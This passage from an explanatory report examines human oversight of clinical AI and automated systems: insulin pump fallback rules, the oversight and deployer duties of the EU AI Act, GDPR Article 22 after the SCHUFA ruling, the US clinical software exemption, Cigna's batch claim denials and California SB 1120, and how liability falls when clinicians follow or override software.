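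The rule for restoring permissions would also need adjusting. Liu and Liu require a person to renew them explicitly, even if the reading has improved. If Control-IQ worked that way, a patient whose sensor lost contact at midnight would have to wake up or stay on preset delivery until morning. Judging by the trial's control group, staying on preset delivery could reduce time in range by about an hour that night. Automatic return seems reasonable after a brief loss of contact, when nothing suggests that the readings are wrong. After a suspicious reading, it is worth interrupting the patient for a finger prick before automation resumes, as the 780G does after it leaves automated mode.

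Restricting a pump's permissions is often better than suspending them all. A missed correction usually means a few more hours of high glucose, but an unneeded one can cause severe hypoglycaemia before morning. A pump with doubtful data should therefore lose permission to give extra insulin before it loses permission to give less. Control-IQ's sleep setting partly does this by disabling correction boluses and relying on basal adjustments. With that setting on, the pump in the example would not have given the 1.7 units, but it would still have raised the basal flow.

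Liu and Liu also hold that acknowledging an alert does not complete a takeover, since the person has to understand the situation and accept responsibility. The Mobi recall shows how this requirement can be dangerous when treatment stops in the meantime, because a sleeping patient cannot accept responsibility and gets no insulin while the pump waits. When a pump is really blocked or has failed, the only remaining fallback is outside the device. The FDA told Mobi users to have a backup method of insulin delivery ready, which usually means injections. An iLet user has no preset rates to copy into another pump, but can work out injected doses from the daily insulin totals that the iLet displays, provided someone has noted them before the screen stops working.

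## European and American law on what the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to give overseers five abilities. The last is the ability to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This condition matters for a device such as an insulin pump, which can be more dangerous if it stops without warning than if it keeps running at preset rates. US federal law has no comparable list, and it exempts some clinical software from regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. Neither the EU nor the US sets a general rule for how many recommendations a clinician has to review.

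### The five abilities in Article 14

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
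- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These abilities mean different things for a head CT tool whose scans a radiologist also reads and for retinal screening software like IDx-DR, whose photographs no clinician reads.

| Ability | Head CT tool | Retinal screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Know its accuracy on the hospital's scanner and follow its flag rate | The same, but with no second reading to compare |
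| Stay aware of automation bias | The radiologist guards against accepting a "clear" result too easily | No clinician reviews the result, but staff and patients may trust it too much |
| Interpret | Know what a score of 0.35 means when the threshold is 0.3 | Know that a negative result covers only one disease |
| Override or reverse | Report a bleed that the tool missed | Call the patient back |
| Stop safely | Read all scans unaided | Send all patients to an eye specialist |

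Monitoring is harder without a reviewer. When a radiologist reads every scan, the hospital can easily count how often the radiologist and the tool disagree. A clinic that uses the retinal software without a reviewer sees only how many patients test positive. To learn how many cases the software misses, the clinic would need a specialist to read some of the images it marked negative, which Article 14 does not explicitly require.

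A manufacturer could plausibly meet the requirement on awareness of automation bias with a warning in the manual and some training. The article does not require evidence that aware overseers catch more errors. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a 20-hour course.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but nobody has to examine the situation first. A radiologist examines each case as part of her ordinary work. In retinal screening, a patient with a false negative has gone home, and no clinician has a reason to open her file. Article 14 also requires that the system can be stopped in a safe state, but stopping it would not help her, because its earlier results would stand. Patients still due for screening would then need specialist appointments, which may not be available, and Article 14 does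 not require a fallback for them.

### How much review Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for diagnoses, so it is hard to read the article as requiring someone to review each medical result before it is used.

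For other systems, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The manufacturer identifies suitable measures before sale, builds some into the product and leaves others for the hospital to carry out. The manufacturer therefore initially decides how much review its product needs.

These requirements allow very different amounts of checking. If a hospital in the EU used DERM, the software that sorts suspicious skin lesions, the maker could tell the hospital to have a clinician check every proposed discharge, one in twenty or none. Overseers could have all five abilities in each case. By the earlier estimate, checking every discharge would catch about two in three of the cancers that DERM misses.

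A strict regulator could still demand more, because the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks. Such a regulator might require a manufacturer to test overseers with planted errors, as Festor's team did in its simulated intensive care unit, and publish the share they stopped. Technical standards could settle the question, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites their delay as one reason why complying with the Act has been harder than expected.

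### What the hospital has to do

The manufacturer must make human oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital (a "deployer" in the Act's terms) must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

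Of the things Article 26 requires for overseers, support could matter most to clinicians. A radiologist with 20 seconds per image may have full authority to override the software but too little time to find a reason to. Yet Article 26 sets no minimum time or staffing level and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources.

The duty to suspend a system is firmer. If a hospital has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities, whether or not a patient has been harmed. Michigan's committee chose to pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020, but an EU hospital would have to pause a high-risk system's alerts if it thought they were endangering patients.

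Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for retinal screening, where a patient with a negative result returns after 12 months, because the hospital could have deleted the record of a missed case by then. Keeping logs at least until the next screening round would suit the purpose better.

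Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, but only if the system is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a regulated product, not because it is on that list. Article 26 therefore does not generally require a hospital to tell a woman that software scored her mammogram, although other laws may.

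### When the duties begin for medical devices

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, set this date and also set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for systems in Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* assigns the 2028 date to AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

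The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical device with AI counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it before sale. This covers the vast majority of AI devices, but not some low-risk ones that manufacturers certify themselves. The Act's duties were originally due to apply to these high-risk devices from 2 August 2027. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so many of today's tools may remain exempt from Article 14's human oversight requirements for years.

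The Omnibus text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law gives equal or better protection. These include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could reduce a manufacturer's oversight duties while leaving the hospital's unchanged. EU device law has rules on safe design and user error but no list of abilities like the one in Article 14, so the Commission might struggle to show that the protection is equal. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts.

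A separate revision of device law could have a much larger effect. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Lawyers at Gleiss Lutz write in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply to these devices. Articles 14 and 26 could therefore never take effect for them.

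The Commission could reintroduce similar duties through later acts under device law, and it would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing them. But Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* notes that no draft of such an act exists. Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026) expects the amount of documentation on human oversight to depend on the final law and on what the Commission adopts. When members of the European Parliament backed the same move during the Omnibus negotiations, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations. Manufacturers have a fair complaint that two sets of rules duplicate paperwork, but this does not justify removing oversight duties before their replacements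 are written.

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A. Gleiss Lutz concluded in May 2026 that they would stay there, but the December 2025 proposal to move them is still before the EU's lawmakers. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, calls that revision of the MDR and IVDR "the critical vehicle" for concerns that the Omnibus did not resolve. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's version largely retains the Commission's proposal.

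The revision could also take software out of Article 14's scope without moving anything between sections. The Commission wants to put much medical software in the lowest risk class by default. Manufacturers can usually certify devices in that class without a notified body, and devices that don't need one are not high-risk under this part of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would end up in that class, because the proposed exceptions are broad.

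### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the decision can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

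In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which had supplied a poor score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without legal protection, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

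The same reasoning could apply to a clinician who discharges patients whenever the software classifies their lesions as benign. Applying it this way would give legal force to the EDPS's idea of quasi-automation. But the court was ruling on credit, and a clinician often has information that a lender does not, such as how the patient looks and what she says. A court would have to decide how strongly the clinician relied on the software.

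Agreement rates alone cannot show how heavily a clinician relies on a program. Suppose two radiologists each agree with a program in 98% of cases. One reads every image before she sees the program's result, and the other opens an image only when the program flags it. Only the second relies heavily on the program. A hospital could demonstrate the difference by recording each clinician's first opinion before showing the program's result.

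Whether Article 22 applies to a decision that no clinician reviews depends mainly on whether it affects the patient significantly enough. Discharge from an urgent cancer pathway probably does. An instruction to return for another eye test in a year is less clear, because the patient stays in the screening programme. Where Article 22 applies and the service relies on consent, patients have a right to human intervention. This is much like the review on request discussed earlier and has the same weakness, because people with a false negative have little reason to ask for it.

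The Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the package's GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

### Software that an American clinician can check

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical software from FDA control. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

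The head CT tool, the mammography programs and IDx-DR all fail the first condition, so the FDA regulates them. A program that reads a patient's record and suggests drugs in line with a published guideline could qualify. Sepsis alarms have been a harder case. The FDA's guidance of September 2022 listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a product the agency regulates, but by then hundreds of hospitals had used Epic's model without an FDA review.

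The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It still expects developers to describe the software's data, logic and limitations in terms the clinician can understand. It also still treats urgent decisions as a poor fit for the exemption, because the clinician may not have time to check the reasoning. But in 2022 the FDA expected software to give a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

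Giving clinicians the ability to review AI recommendations has nearly opposite legal effects in the EU and the US. The EU will require it, along with evidence of accuracy and much else, before a manufacturer can sell high-risk software. In the US, it can help exempt the software from FDA regulation. Neither system checks whether clinicians actually review the recommendations.

Price's objection to leaving so much to the individual clinician applies most directly here. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Price argued that policymakers wrongly expect a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both. Such a combination can also have the weaknesses of both, or new ones. The exemption relies on a similar expectation, because it lets the FDA stay out when a clinician could in principle find the software's mistakes. Jabbour's experiment gives some reason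 to doubt that clinicians will find them, because those in the study followed a biased model even when explanations exposed its fault.

The exemption still makes sense for simple tools. If a program applies a published guideline and shows which rule it used, a clinician can check its recommendation about as easily as she could look up the guideline, and an FDA review would add expense for little benefit. The exemption is harder to justify for a model that combines hundreds of inputs. A clinician can read a description of the model's logic but cannot test its accuracy across thousands of patients, as a regulator or hospital could.

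### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

The best-known example of doctors signing decisions with little review comes from insurance. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If the claim did not match the list, it went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches.

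At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. They would take 10,000 hours at the two minutes per case assumed in earlier examples, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months, and almost all of the time saved came from not reading the files.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI and that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. A patient with an unexpected bill is indeed better off than one who never had the test, and some mismatches may need no medical judgement. But these points support automatic denial rather than the doctor's review, because a signature adds nothing to a claim that needs no judgement, and 1.2 seconds is too short to judge one that does. Appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes, since ProPublica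 reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

California responded to concerns about automated denials with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The state used its power over insurers, as Utah used its power over medical licensing for the Doctronic waiver. Under SB 1120, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any algorithm or software tool, whether or not it counts as AI, and applies to reviews after treatment too.

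SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, but an insurer would find it hard to defend denials made in 1.2 seconds, because nobody can consider a patient's history that quickly. The law lists the evidence a reviewer must consider. That requirement is harder to meet with just a signature than Article 14's list of abilities, which a reviewer can have without ever using.

The law lets insurers approve claims automatically. This is a sensible way to save time, because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial can deprive the patient of treatment. A similar rule for DERM would require a clinician to consider the photographs and history before any discharge, but let the software keep patients on the urgent pathway by itself. The service would then have to pay for every second read and any extra appointments that result.

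SB 1120 does not cover everyone in California, because federal law largely prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their staff's medical claims themselves, even if those employers hire an insurer to process the claims.

### Who is liable after a clinician follows or overrides the software

In the US, a patient who sues a clinician for malpractice generally has to show that the care fell below the professional standard and caused an injury. Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen applied this test to AI advice in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They assumed that a wrong treatment injures the patient.

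| The AI recommends | Is the advice right? | If the physician follows it | If the physician overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Good outcome, no liability | Injury and liability |
| Standard care | No | Injury but no liability | Good outcome, no liability |
| Unusual care | Yes | Good outcome, no liability | Injury but no liability |
| Unusual care | No | Injury and liability | Good outcome, no liability |

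The physician is liable in only two of the eight situations, and in both she has departed from standard care. Whether the AI was right does not alone determine liability. If it correctly recommends an unusually high dose for one patient, a physician who gives the usual dose is not liable, even though the patient suffers. The law therefore encourages physicians to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, and advice that could improve on standard care goes unused. This could change if following accurate software becomes part of the professional standard.

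Juries may also treat an ignored warning as evidence of carelessness. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if they heard that AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if they heard that AI had missed it too. This supports Toro-Tobon's concern that clinicians take a legal risk when they override a flag. A radiologist who fears that risk may recall more healthy patients, wrongly overturning a larger share of correct "clear" readings.

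The software's maker can also be liable, but in the US a clinician's involvement may give it a defence. Under the learned intermediary rule, drug and device manufacturers can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the physician instead. Courts have had few chances to decide how this rule applies to AI. If no clinician reviews the decision, the defence is much weaker, and the patient's claim is more likely to be against the maker or the clinic that chose the software.

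The EU is making claims against manufacturers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker remains fully liable to the patient even when someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. A company whose program misses a bleed because of a defect therefore could not reduce the patient's claim by arguing that a radiologist should have caught it.

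The radiologist's liability still depends on national law and is generally based on negligence. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' mistakes and for their own, such as keeping a tool in use after staff report that it is failing. Once Article 26 applies to medical devices, a patient's lawyer could cite its requirement to suspend a risky system to show what a careful hospital would have done.
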